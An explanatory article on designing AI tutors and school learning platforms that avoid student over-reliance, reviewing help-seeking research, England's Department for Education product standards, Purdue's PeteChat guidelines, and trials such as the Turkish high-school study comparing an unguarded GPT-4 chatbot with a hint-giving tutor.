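# Designing AI tutors and learning platforms that do not encourage over-reliance

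## How help from a chatbot can aid or replace learning

An AI tutor is a chatbot that helps students with schoolwork in ordinary language. Some companies and universities build chatbots for teaching, but many students use a general one such as ChatGPT. Either kind can explain a method, check a step or write out a whole solution. In autumn 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). Of these teenagers, 54% had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, and 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

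Suppose one such student has to add 2/3 and 1/4. She adds the tops, adds the bottoms and writes 3/7. Her teacher marks it wrong, and she is stuck. She could type any of four requests:

- "What is 2/3 + 1/4?"
- "Can I have a hint?"
- "I added 3 and 4 to get 7. Is that step right?"
- "Why can't I just add the bottoms?"

Suppose a student adds 2/3 and 1/4 and gets 3/7. If she asks a chatbot for the answer, it gives her 11/12 and she has nothing left to do. If she asks for a hint, a good one might be to ask her whether 3/7 is more or less than 2/3. It is less, so it can't be the sum. If she asks the chatbot to check her step, it would show her where she went wrong. If she asks for an explanation, it could say that thirds and quarters are pieces of different sizes, so she has to cut both into twelfths before she can count them together. After a hint, a check or an explanation, she still has to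 do the sum.

*Help-seeking* is the process in which a student decides that she needs help, chooses what kind and asks for it. *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* (Nelson-Le Gall, 1985) divides requests by purpose. A student who makes an *executive* request wants somebody else to solve the problem for her, while one who makes an *instrumental* request wants only as much help as she needs to solve it herself. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) applies the same division to chatbots and gives "Can you just give me the answer to this problem?" as an example of an executive request.

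Nelson-Le Gall accepted that some problems call for executive help, and objected only to a student's continued reliance on more help than she needs. Much of the chapter defends asking for help. Earlier psychologists had treated requests for help as a sign of dependence, so they considered the drawbacks of asking but overlooked the drawbacks of not asking. A child who works at a problem for an hour without progress, to avoid looking like a failure, may seem persistent but learn very little. Nelson-Le Gall also cites a 1980 study by Webb in which high school students worked on a hard mathematics problem in small groups. The students who did best on similar problems afterwards had both given explanations and asked for them. This is only a correlation, and stronger students may simply ask better questions.

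*RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how a student asks for help from what she does with the reply, which it calls *response-use*. A student working on a fraction problem might ask for the answer outright, get 11/12, and then work backwards until she sees where the twelve came from. Or she might ask an excellent question about denominators, skim the explanation and copy the number at the bottom. Jin and colleagues grade both the request and the response-use by how much the student engages, which gives nine patterns of reliance.

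*Over-reliance* means using a chatbot to do the thinking that a task was meant to train. Copying the chatbot's answer of 11/12 onto the worksheet is a clear example. The wording of a student's request is not enough on its own to show over-reliance.

### How much help to give

Designers of a tutor have to decide how much help it should give. Suppose a student adds 2/3 and 1/4 and gets 3/7. If the tutor gives her the answer, 11/12, she makes no more errors and finishes sooner, but she doesn't practice finding the common denominator, which was the purpose of the exercise. If it holds the method back, she may discover it herself, or she may stay stuck and give up. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who studied tutoring software long before chatbots, named this problem the *assistance dilemma*.

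Advocates of direct instruction and advocates of discovery have long argued over this dilemma under other names. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* sets out Koedinger and Aleven's view that neither side will turn out to be right in general. The best level of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows. A student who has never seen a common denominator probably needs someone to show her one, but once she has found twenty herself, she gains little from watching another and loses a chance to practise. "Never give the answer" is therefore doubtful as a universal rule, though it may still be a good default for a tutor that can't tell whether a student is at the first stage or the second.

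Teachers often handle the problem by reducing help over time. *Scaffolding* is temporary support that lets a learner do a task she could not yet do alone, and *fading* is its gradual removal. With fractions, a tutor might work one example in full, leave the final addition blank in the next, leave the conversion to twelfths blank in the one after, and then set a problem with no steps filled in. Following the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, Nelson-Le Gall describes a similar process in which an adult at first plans, monitors and checks the child's work, and the child gradually takes over those jobs. If a chatbot gives the same full help on the tenth problem as on the first, the help fades only if the student stops asking for it.

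Students are not especially good at judging how much help they need. Many older tutoring programs had a hint button that gave a more specific hint with each press, and the last hint was often the answer. Some students clicked straight through to the last hint, a form of *help abuse*, which means taking more help than one needs. Others made error after error without ever pressing the button, which is *help avoidance*. Aleven and colleagues classed 72% of the student actions they observed as unproductive help-seeking.

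A student has to know enough to notice what she doesn't know, as Nelson-Le Gall points out, so the students who need help most can be the least able to ask for it well. In a 1976 experiment that the chapter describes, three-year-olds needed more help with a problem than four- and five-year-olds did, but ignored the tutor more often. Students who mainly want to look competent also tend to avoid asking, because a request draws attention to what they can't do. Because a chatbot has no classroom audience, it may well reduce this kind of avoidance, but it could also make help easier to abuse.

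A hint button at least limits the harm to learning, because the people who built the program chose the problem, wrote the hints and put them in order, and the student decides only when to press. With a chatbot, she also decides what to ask for, how to word it, how much of the task to hand over and what to do with the reply. Jin and colleagues contrast older tutors, whose designers fixed the guidance in advance, with chatbots, which give students far more freedom and therefore more responsibility. This requires *self-regulation*, a learner's own planning, monitoring and adjusting of study.

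Designers can make some of those decisions for students. A *guardrail* is any instruction or interface limit that restricts a chatbot to tutoring. The most common is *answer-withholding*, where the tutor gives hints, questions or partial steps instead of the full solution. *Friction* is a deliberate extra step before help appears, such as a required attempt. The other approach is to train students to make better decisions themselves. The Help Tutor, an older program, tried to do this by giving students feedback on how they used hints.

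### Harmless offloading and misplaced trust

*Cognitive offloading* means handing mental work to a tool, and people do it constantly. It harms learning only when the work is what the student is meant to learn. If our student meets 2/3 + 1/4 years later, in the middle of a physics problem, she can let a chatbot add the fractions without losing anything the physics lesson was meant to teach.

Jin and colleagues distinguish *focal* knowledge, which an activity exists to teach, from *supporting* knowledge, which a student needs to complete the activity but which is secondary to its goal. In their example, a statistics lesson uses the programming language Python to teach hypothesis testing. The meaning of a p-value is focal, and the Python is supporting. By that division, a student who has a chatbot write the code has offloaded only supporting work, while one who has it interpret the p-value has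 skipped what the lesson was meant to teach. The same code would be focal in a programming course, so nobody can recognise over-reliance from a chat log without also knowing why the teacher set the task.

Trusting a wrong answer is a separate problem that is often also called over-reliance. Jin and colleagues note that some researchers study whether learners can judge the accuracy of AI output, while others, including themselves, study whether learners stay in charge of their learning. Chen uses "over-reliance" in the accuracy sense in *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning*, a summary of doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon University. In one experiment it describes, 95 people judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was appropriate, sometimes with advice from an AI. When the AI gave written reasons, people were less likely to reject good advice, but also more likely to accept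 bad advice.

Believing a chatbot's mistakes and letting it do the thinking are separate problems, and a student can have either one without the other. A student who copies a correct answer of 11/12 believes nothing false but misses the practice the exercise was meant to give. Another student might work hard through a faulty explanation and learn something untrue. More accurate chatbots should help the second student but not the first, and they might make the first student's problem worse, since copied answers would more often be right.

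### How to tell whether students learned

A student's score while using a chatbot is a poor measure of what she has learned, because it reflects the chatbot's work as well as her own. The main measure of learning is therefore an *unassisted test*, which students take without the AI.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how far the two can diverge. Three hundred students take a test on fractions and then practise for a month. A third use only a textbook, a third use a chatbot that gives answers, and a third use a chatbot that gives only hints. Then they all take a test without help. Scores are averages out of 100.

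| Group | Test before | Practice score | Unassisted test after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook only | 45 | 70 | 62 |
| Chatbot that gives answers | 45 | 92 | 54 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 45 | 84 | 64 |

Students using the chatbot that gives answers scored 22 points above the textbook group in practice but 8 points below it on the test, so practice scores alone are a misleading way to choose between the two. The chatbot users did learn something, improving by 9 points, from 45 to 54, but the textbook group improved by 17. A trial in Turkish high schools compared three groups much like these.

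Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers convert such gaps into *standard deviations* (SD). An SD is the typical spread of scores among students; if the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students fall within one SD of the average. The effect of a tool is

effect = (average with the tool − average without it) ÷ SD.

If the standard deviation (SD) of scores on the invented test is 20 points, the effect compared with the textbook is (54 − 62) ÷ 20 = −0.4 SD for the chatbot that gives answers and (64 − 62) ÷ 20 = 0.1 SD for the one that gives hints.

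An effect of 0.1 SD is small. It would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. A cheap tool that did this for a whole school system could still be worth having. The effect is also hard to detect, because a simple trial needs roughly 1,600 students in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it. A result of "no difference" from a trial with fifty students in each group is therefore weak evidence against an effect of this size. The figure also depends on who takes the test. In a class whose scores vary less, with an SD of 10, the same two points would count as 0.2 SD.

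The choice of comparison matters at least as much. The hints chatbot has an effect of 0.5 SD compared with the chatbot that gives answers, so withholding answers made a better chatbot. Its effect compared with the textbook is 0.1 SD. A company could truthfully advertise either figure, but only the second measures how much better off students were than with no chatbot at all.

The timing of a test also affects the result. A test in the last ten minutes of a lesson partly measures what students can still remember from the first ten. A test some weeks later better measures what they have retained. Jin and colleagues list short-lived retention among the risks that earlier studies of AI in learning have documented.

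Chen also followed 148 undergraduates in a discrete mathematics course that offered an AI chatbot. Students who got access earlier had higher homework scores but no better exam scores. Students who asked the chatbot directly for solutions scored 0.55 SD lower than the others. Asking for solutions may have lowered their scores, but students who were already struggling may also have had more reason to ask, and they would have scored lower anyway. Chen acknowledges this possibility for chatbot use in general.

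*Random assignment* deals with this. When chance decides who gets which tool, the groups start out alike on average in motivation, prior knowledge and anything nobody thought to measure, so the tool must have caused any later gap larger than chance would produce. But keeping the groups apart has become harder. More than half of American teenagers already use chatbots for schoolwork, so some students in a "textbook only" group will use one at home, and the trial will then understate the tool's effect, good or bad.

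## England's standards for AI products used in schools

In England, the government now recommends how much help an AI tutor should give by default. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* is a set of product safety standards for companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges. An earlier version, *Generative AI* (2025), covered matters such as filtering out harmful content. On 19 January 2026 the department added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation.

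The cognitive development section covers over-reliance, which the Department for Education calls "cognitive deskilling" and "cognitive offloading". In the speech announcing the update (Department for Education, *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*), the education secretary said the standards would stop AI from substituting for cognitive development. *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (Davies, 2026) traces many of the new rules to discussions with students about AI in education.

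The section applies to products that students use themselves, such as chatbots and personal tutors. The department's list of examples omits research and writing aids, but the list is not meant to be complete. The standards cover products that companies market or schools provide for education, so they mostly exclude general chatbots that students use at home on their own accounts.

### The rules

By default, a product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete *worked examples*, which are problems with every step of the solution written out. The department expects it to do four things instead:

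- start with hints or partial steps and add detail gradually;
- ask the student for some input before it gives an answer or explanation, such as a first step, an account of what she understands so far, or an answer to a question about one part of the problem;
- show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt";
- create friction, or require a teacher's approval, before a student can switch from tutoring to a mode where full solutions are easier to get, such as a writing aid.

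Some commercial chatbots let students switch tutoring off freely, which the last of these rules would prohibit. The department allows exceptions only in specific cases and names just one, reviewing prior knowledge. A student revising fractions before an algebra lesson could presumably see a full solution straight away.

Products should also detect when a student asks them to do her work. The department gives four examples: she clicks a button that reveals a solution or worked example, pastes text into an answer box, accepts an auto-complete suggestion that fills in most of an answer, or picks an option such as "complete this for me". Teachers should get regular figures on how often students ask the product to do their work and how much of it the product does.

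Under the remaining rules, the company should consult teachers, psychologists and child safety experts, train its technical staff in child safety, and have experts monitor how the product affects students' development. It should also publish a child-development impact plan with design hypotheses, outcome measures and review intervals. For example, the company might hypothesize that students do better on later tests when a tutor gives hints before solutions, and check this every term.

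Such plans could produce useful evidence. But the department doesn't ask for an unassisted test or a comparison group, so a company could choose practice scores as its outcome measure, and those can rise even when students are learning less.

### A session that follows the rules

Suppose a student's homework asks what a coat cost before a 20% discount reduced it to £60. The answer is £75, but a common mistake is to add 20% of £60 and get £72. This invented session would meet the standards.

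| What happens | Rule it meets |
|---|---|
| The student types in the problem and asks for the answer. The tutor replies, "What would you do first, and why?" | Ask for input before an answer or explanation |
| She adds 20% of £60 and gets £72. The tutor replies, "Try checking that. What is £72 with 20% off?" | Start with a hint |
| She gets £57.60, so £72 must be wrong, but she can't see why. The tutor replies, "The 20% came off the old price, not off £60. What percentage of the old price is left?" | Add detail gradually |
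| She writes 80%, then works out 80% of £60 and gets £48. The tutor now shows the solution: £60 is 80% of the old price, so 1% is £0.75 and 100% is £75. | Show a full solution only after a genuine attempt |
| She tries to open the platform's writing aid, which gives fuller answers. The platform asks her teacher to approve the switch. | Friction or teacher approval before a change of mode |
| The platform adds her request for the answer, and the solution it showed, to the teacher's weekly figures. | Detect offloading and report it |

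The tutor also avoids "I" and flattery, which the department discourages in other sections of the standards.

After showing the solution, the tutor could check whether the student can now solve such a problem herself by asking for the original price of a bicycle that costs £90 after a 25% discount. None of the rules requires this, so a tutor could comply fully and still let her write down £75 without trying another problem.

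### Genuine attempts and pasted text

The department doesn't define a genuine attempt. If any typed answer counts, a student can enter "5" and collect the solution. If the tutor insists on a correct first step, a student who has no idea how to start never gets the solution, though she may need it most. A language model could judge her effort, but she might type "I don't get percentages" either because she doesn't understand them or because she wants the solution quickly. Researchers have also tried delaying access to the solution, which is easier for software to enforce, but a student can wait without thinking about the problem.

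The tutor in the coat session withheld the solution until the student had made two wrong calculations. A tutor that gave the solution after the student answered £72 would arguably also have complied with the attempt rule, but it would have skipped most of the hints. The department doesn't specify a number of hints or attempts, and the right number probably depends on the student and the problem.

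Offloading is also hard to detect. A student who pastes a paragraph into an answer box may have copied it from another chatbot or written it herself in a word processor. A paste detector misses a student who retypes a chatbot's answer by hand. A student who relies on predictive text because of a disability could look like a heavy offloader. Researchers are still testing whether software can detect passive use from chat logs, which contain more information than a click or a paste.

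Some offloading is also harmless, but a product can't identify which without information about why the teacher set the task. A student who makes three honest attempts and then clicks to see the solution has followed the rules, but the department lists that click as an example of offloading. A teacher who sees only the weekly count couldn't distinguish her from a classmate who tried to get the solution without doing any work.

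To make the standards easier to interpret, the department is working with the University of Oxford on an online collection of practical examples. The *Call for Submissions* from AIEOU, the university's group on AI in education, invites people to contribute imagined products and conversations.

### Guidance and certification

The standards are guidance to suppliers, not statute. In some older sections, such as those on privacy and intellectual property, the department lists laws that following the standards could help a company meet. It lists none under cognitive development, so a company whose tutor gives full solutions breaks no law named there. Its main risk is that schools decline to buy the product. Davies suspected in January that many tools already in schools would not yet meet the standards.

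Since then, the government has moved towards enforcement. In April 2026 the minister Olivia Bailey told Parliament that the Department for Education was encouraging companies to comply and was considering a consultation on certification (Parallel Parliament, *Primary Education*, 2026). The department has since opened that consultation, which covers AI and other education technology. Lucas (2026) reported in *Ed tech certification scheme* on 10 November that the department would run the scheme itself and might make participation a legal requirement if too few companies joined.

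Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools and would require companies to design products that minimise the risk of "emotional or developmental harm to children", wording broad enough to include over-reliance. A week later, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported remarks by the education minister Paul Waugh. Its headline is hard to reconcile with the standards, which list chatbots and personal tutors among the products schools might use.

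A certificate would be worth little if the department relied on a company's own account of how its tutor behaves. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education platforms, told Parliament that current approaches rely on documents and do not test whether systems work safely in practice. It recommended independent audits of how systems behave. An audit of the rule on full solutions could be quite simple. Testers would pose as students, ask for answers in a few hundred different ways and count how often the tutor gives one before the student has attempted the problem. The count would show whether the tutor follows the rule, but not whether students learn from it.

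### Beginners and worked examples

The ban on worked examples by default conflicts with a well-known finding in psychology. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), John Sweller and Graham Cooper had some students solve a series of algebra problems, while others alternated between studying a worked example and solving a similar problem. The students given examples finished the practice faster, and they later solved problems of the same type faster and with fewer errors. They had no such advantage on problems with a different structure.

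Many later experiments have found that novices often learn more from studying solutions than from solving every problem unaided, which psychologists call the *worked-example effect*. The usual explanation is that a beginner searching for a solution has to keep the goal, her current step and several possible next steps in mind at once, which leaves little attention for the method. With an example, she doesn't have to search, so she can attend to the method.

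Worked examples help less as students gain experience. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples* (2001), Slava Kalyuga and colleagues found that examples helped trade apprentices at first, but that after more training the apprentices learned more by solving problems. The department's one named exception therefore looks backwards. A product may show full solutions to students reviewing what they already know, who probably gain least from them, but should withhold them from students new to the material. The exception makes more sense as a way to limit harm, since a student who can already do a problem loses less when someone does it for her.

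Defenders of the ban can reply that examples help only when students study them. Students in Sweller and Cooper's experiments couldn't just copy each example, because it solved a different problem from the one they then had to do, but they can copy a chatbot's solution to a homework problem. In a small study of people learning physics, Michelene Chi and colleagues (1989) found that the more successful students explained the steps to themselves much more as they read examples. Those students may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that students learn little just from being shown an example. The ban also leaves teachers free to work through examples in class before students use the tutor.

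This reply justifies withholding the solution to the problem the student has been set, but it is a much weaker argument against showing her examples of other problems. If she is stuck on the coat, a tutor could show her how to find the old price of the £90 bicycle, ask her why the method divides by 0.75 and then return her to the coat. She could study the method without having an answer to copy. However, the bicycle solution is still a complete worked example, so a product that follows the standards should not offer it by default.

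How much time beginners lose to the ban depends on how the tutor applies it. A beginner loses a minute or so if one short attempt unlocks an example, but could lose the whole lesson if the tutor keeps asking her questions about a method she has never seen. A designer could reduce the delay with partly completed examples, which seem to count as the "partial steps" the department wants. The department could also add a second exception, for worked examples of similar problems when a topic is new.

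### Guidelines from Purdue and Microsoft

Two other groups have written guidelines that overlap with England's. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Tutor, Not Solver*, describe PeteChat, a chatbot that they built for a Python programming course at Purdue University in the United States. They interviewed two teaching assistants, an interface designer and a software developer from their own team, and drew up eight principles:

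- act as a tutor, not a solver, by giving hints and avoiding direct answers;
- ground replies in the course's own materials;
- protect academic integrity with guardrails and reminders on homework;
- reduce the teaching assistants' workload;
- make the interface clear, with sample questions to start from;
- let staff control the content and tone;
- show sources and admit uncertainty;
- offer study plans and practice quizzes that fit the time a student has.

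Most of these principles are about running a good course assistant, and only those on tutoring and academic integrity directly restrict answers. The choice of interviewees probably explains some of the difference from England's list. Teaching assistants complained about students who asked for regrades without giving a reason, and a principle about the assistants' workload followed. The team interviewed no students, but it analysed 284 messages from 31 conversations with an early version of PeteChat that had no guardrails.

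Half of those messages came from students. Ten of the 142 (7%) asked outright for an answer, and another 19 tested what the chatbot would do. This is some evidence that guardrails were needed, but the share asking for answers was small, and students who wanted answers could get them from ChatGPT. The teaching assistants believed that many did. They reported homework scores above 95% alongside falling exam results. Over-reliance would produce that pattern, but the report reflects the impressions of only two people.

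PeteChat doesn't have to judge whether an attempt is genuine, because it never gives the full solution to a current assignment, however many times a student tries. Instructors tag current assignments, and the software compares each question with them. If a question matches, the student gets hints and a reminder about academic integrity. If she persists, PeteChat offers to explain the underlying concept or refers her to a teaching assistant's or instructor's office hours. Withholding the solution is stricter than England's rule, and it could leave a student stuck the night before a deadline.

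*Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* is Microsoft's review of published studies, written mainly for teachers. Its summary gives four guidelines: wait until students have mastered the basics of a subject before introducing AI, teach them what AI can and can't do, use it to supplement ordinary teaching, and choose designs that keep students engaged. The second is mostly about misplaced trust, while the other three address over-reliance more directly.

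England's Department for Education would let beginners use a tutor that gives hints, while Microsoft would have them learn the basics without AI first. One reason for Microsoft's advice is an experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, in which chatbots did the most harm to the Python learners who knew least at the start. Another is a study by Kreijkes and colleagues, in which 344 secondary school students read short history passages. Three days later, the students remembered and understood passages better if they had only taken notes on them than if they had used a chatbot, with or without notes.

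The review also gives a reason to doubt that hints are enough. In a trial with 450 university students, Thoeni and Fryer found that a tutor that taught by asking questions had no significant effect on test scores, though a trial of that size could miss a small benefit. But in a Harvard physics course, Kestin and colleagues found that students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class with an instructor. Both tutors were built for teaching, so whether a tutor has guardrails doesn't explain the different results. The difference must come from something more specific about the tutors, or from the students, the subject or what each tutor was compared with.

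None of the three documents reports a test of its own rules. The Department for Education cites no studies in its cognitive development section. Li and colleagues state that they have no data on learning from the redesigned PeteChat. Microsoft draws on experiments with particular tools, but no study in its review compared classes that followed the four guidelines with classes that did not. There is separate evidence for some of the advice. Lee and colleagues, for instance, interrupted students every 15 minutes to compare their own estimate of what they had learned with an AI's prediction. These students' learning gains averaged 16.3%, compared with 7.4% for a control group.

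## A Turkish school trial of hints instead of answers

The best way to judge a rule against giving answers is to compare a chatbot that follows it with one that doesn't. A trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 came closest to this. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. Some classes had a chatbot that answered whatever students asked, others had one that gave hints, and the control classes had only their textbooks and notes. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

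Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part, in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic, such as probability or the equations of lines, and solved examples on the board. Students next worked through practice problems with whatever help their group was allowed. They then put away their books and laptops and took an exam in which each question closely resembled one of the practice problems. Practice and exam both counted towards their grades, which gave students a reason to try hard in the exam but also to copy answers during practice.

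The researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups. The school fills its ordinary classes at random, so the groups should have started out alike, and their average grades from the previous year were almost identical. The main results leave out the honours classes, which the school doesn't fill at random. Students in the same class share a teacher and a timetable, so a thousand students in fifty classes provide less information than a thousand students assigned one by one. The researchers' main estimates of uncertainty allow for this.

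### The two prompts

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, includes the instructions given to both chatbots. Both ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and looked much like ChatGPT.

The prompt for the first, GPT Base, contained the text of the problem and a short instruction to tutor the student, ending "Please follow the student's instructions carefully." Students who asked for the answer usually got one, but GPT-4 had to produce it without being given the solution.

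The instructions for the second, GPT Tutor, ran to most of a page. They told GPT-4 to:

- ask what the student had done so far and where she was stuck, and give no help until she replied;
- explain any mistake, then offer as little information as possible, adding more only if she still struggled;
- tell her whether her answer was right, and ask her to explain a right answer that she had reached without guidance;
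- never give the full solution, and ignore requests to role-play or to override these rules.

Teachers at the school supplied the rest. For each problem they wrote out one or more correct solutions, the mistakes students were likely to make, and how to respond to each. One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The notes gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps leading to it:

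1. The slope of the given line is 2/3.
2. Parallel lines have equal slopes, so the new line also has slope 2/3.
3. A line with that slope through (−2, 3) is y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2).
4. Simplify.

If a student hadn't started, GPT Tutor was supposed to ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she thought the slope was 2, it was supposed to point out that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope directly. GPT Tutor's ban on full solutions was stricter than England's rule and closer to the one in Purdue's PeteChat.

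### Scores with and without the chatbots

The estimates below adjust for students' previous grades, their teacher, the grader, the grade level and the session. Scores are out of 100. The last column gives a 95% interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

| Group | Practice score | Unassisted exam score | Exam difference from control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes (control) | 28.4 | 32.1 | – |
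| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | −5.4 (−9.7 to −1.1) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | −0.4 (−2.9 to 2.1) |

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. These percentages are large partly because the problems were hard and the control group scored only 28 out of 100.

On the exam, GPT Base students scored 17% below the control group, a loss of about 0.2 SD. The evidence of harm is fairly strong, but the size of the harm is uncertain, since the interval runs from 1 point to nearly 10. A simpler comparison of the groups' averages, which the researchers had also committed to before the trial, gives a smaller loss of 3.5 points, or 11%.

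GPT Tutor students did about as well on the exam as students with textbooks. The interval extends to a benefit of about 0.08 SD, so any gain is probably small. In the simpler analysis, GPT Tutor students scored 2.8 points higher than GPT Base students. The interval for that difference, 0.5 to 5.2 points, may be too narrow because the analysis doesn't account for students being in the same classes.

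GPT Base helped weaker students most during practice, which narrowed the spread of scores. On the exam, the spread was no narrower than in the control group. A teacher who saw only the practice sheets could have concluded that GPT Base was helping weaker students catch up.

### What students asked for

The researchers sorted each student's first message about each problem by type. In the last session, 36% of first messages to GPT Base asked for the answer and another 26% just pasted in the question. Students using GPT Tutor more often began with an attempt at an answer. These attempts made up 24% of their first messages in that session, and pasted questions made up 13%. They also sent more messages per problem and spent about two minutes longer with the tutor in each session.

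These categories are rough. The researchers counted "can u solve this question" as a request for help, although it is an executive request. They also labelled one common message to GPT Tutor, "can you help me figure out how to solve this problem?", as a template, which suggests that the software supplied the wording. Attempts were no more common in the last session than in the first, when they made up 27% of first messages. The logs show that the two groups used their chatbots differently, but they are weaker evidence that GPT Tutor taught students to ask for help well.

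Students were poor judges of how much the chatbots had helped them. In a short survey after each exam, GPT Base students didn't report learning less or performing worse than the control group, though their scores were lower. GPT Tutor students thought they had done better, though they hadn't. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that even high achievers were too optimistic. Both chatbot groups also said they would trade more exam time for a chatbot's help than the control group would. A company that judged its tutor by student satisfaction could easily conclude that either chatbot improved learning.

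### Hints and correct answers

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers, prompted students to attempt the problem first, and had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Most of its errors were in method, not arithmetic.

GPT Base's errors seem to explain most of the gap between its 48% improvement in practice scores and GPT Tutor's 127%. Bastani and colleagues estimated how scores varied with GPT Base's error rate on each problem. On problems that GPT Base always got right, they estimated that its students scored 36 points above the control group in practice, about the same as the 34 points for GPT Tutor. The gap therefore shows very little about which chatbot taught better.

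Wrong answers seem to explain less of the harm on the exam. For problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, the same estimates imply a loss of 3.5 points on the matching exam questions, compared with 5.4 points overall. The margin of error is wide enough to include no loss at all, but the researchers give two other reasons to blame copying:

- When GPT Base tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, its students did worse on that problem, but not detectably worse on the matching exam question. If they had learned the wrong method, they should have done worse on both.
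- Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as errors of method. Students who read the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors, since they knew arithmetic fairly well.

Both patterns are what we would expect if students copied without reading. But the trial can't show that withholding answers was enough to prevent the harm. That would take at least one more group, with a chatbot that had the teachers' solutions and gave them to anyone who asked. A fifth group could have used a chatbot that withheld answers but had no solutions. A school that adopted only the line forbidding full solutions in 2023 might have got a tutor that gave hints towards wrong answers.

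The results might also be different today. GPT-4 struggled with many of these problems, while a current chatbot would solve nearly all of them. An unguarded chatbot would now mislead students less often, but they would have more reason to copy its answers, so it's unclear whether it would do more or less harm than GPT Base did. Chatbots were also new to students then, and many students have since had years of practice getting answers from them.

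### Preventing harm and improving learning

The trial suggests that the guarded tutor, GPT Tutor, removed most or all of the harm that the unguarded one did, but did not measurably improve learning. A school would therefore benefit from giving GPT Tutor to students who would otherwise use an ordinary chatbot, but the exam scores do not justify buying laptops for students who would otherwise work from a textbook.

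Summaries of the trial often lose this distinction. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that Turkish students who used AI to study mathematics learned less than those who practised without it, but this is true only of those who used GPT Base. The trial also does not rule out that a different AI tutor could improve learning. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (Dolan, 2026), co-author Alp Sungu points out that the team tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering".

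Students who used GPT Tutor did much better in practice but no better on the exam, possibly because the hints gave away too much of the solution. A hint could include the next step, so a student who kept saying she was stuck might have collected most of a solution and written down the right answer without learning to find the steps herself. Later designs are meant to prevent this. NUMI, for example, adds a mastery rule to a guarded tutor.

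The Harvard physics tutor, whose students learned about twice as much as those in an active-learning class, had similar restrictions. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes the tutor's instructions to reveal one step at a time, keep replies to a few sentences and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. Gregory Kestin, who developed the tutor, credits its success to teaching practices like these. He may be right, but the two tutors were used differently. The Harvard tutor replaced a class, while GPT Tutor helped students practice after a teacher had already explained the topic, so it probably had less to add.

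Both conclusions rest on one school, one subject and exams taken minutes after practice. A difference measured that soon might fade within a week or grow as later topics build on earlier ones. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a later chess experiment in which the gap between groups remained weeks after training ended.

### Ten minutes of help from an accurate chatbot

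A newer set of experiments avoided the problem of wrong answers by giving the AI the correct solution to each problem in advance. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned some participants to get help with fraction problems from GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. These participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

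In the first experiment, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, with or without the chatbot. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Each problem had a skip button, and people could skip without losing money because pay didn't depend on correct answers. The researchers used skipping to measure persistence, or willingness to keep trying.

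The second experiment repeated this with a short test beforehand, and the third used reading questions like those in the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each session took about 15 minutes, including roughly ten of practice. These are the results on the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct: AI group | Correct: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
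| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result almost certainly overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to solve at least three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that check by copying. The rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members.

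The second experiment fixed this by excluding people based on the pretest, which everyone took without help. The gap in correct answers fell from 17 percentage points to 6 (0.2 SD, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.36). That is close to the loss among GPT Base students in Turkey, although the people, problems and model were different. GPT-5 had the right solutions, so wrong answers can't be the main cause. A chatbot can evidently make people do worse on their own later even when its answers are correct.

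The evidence on persistence is more mixed. People who had used the chatbot skipped more problems in all three experiments, but the difference in the second, which was the largest experiment and the better of the two on fractions, could have been chance. The researchers also counted skipped problems as wrong, so the measures of skipping and performance overlap. Extra skips could explain at most about half of the gap in correct answers in each experiment. The rest came from people who tried a problem and got it wrong.

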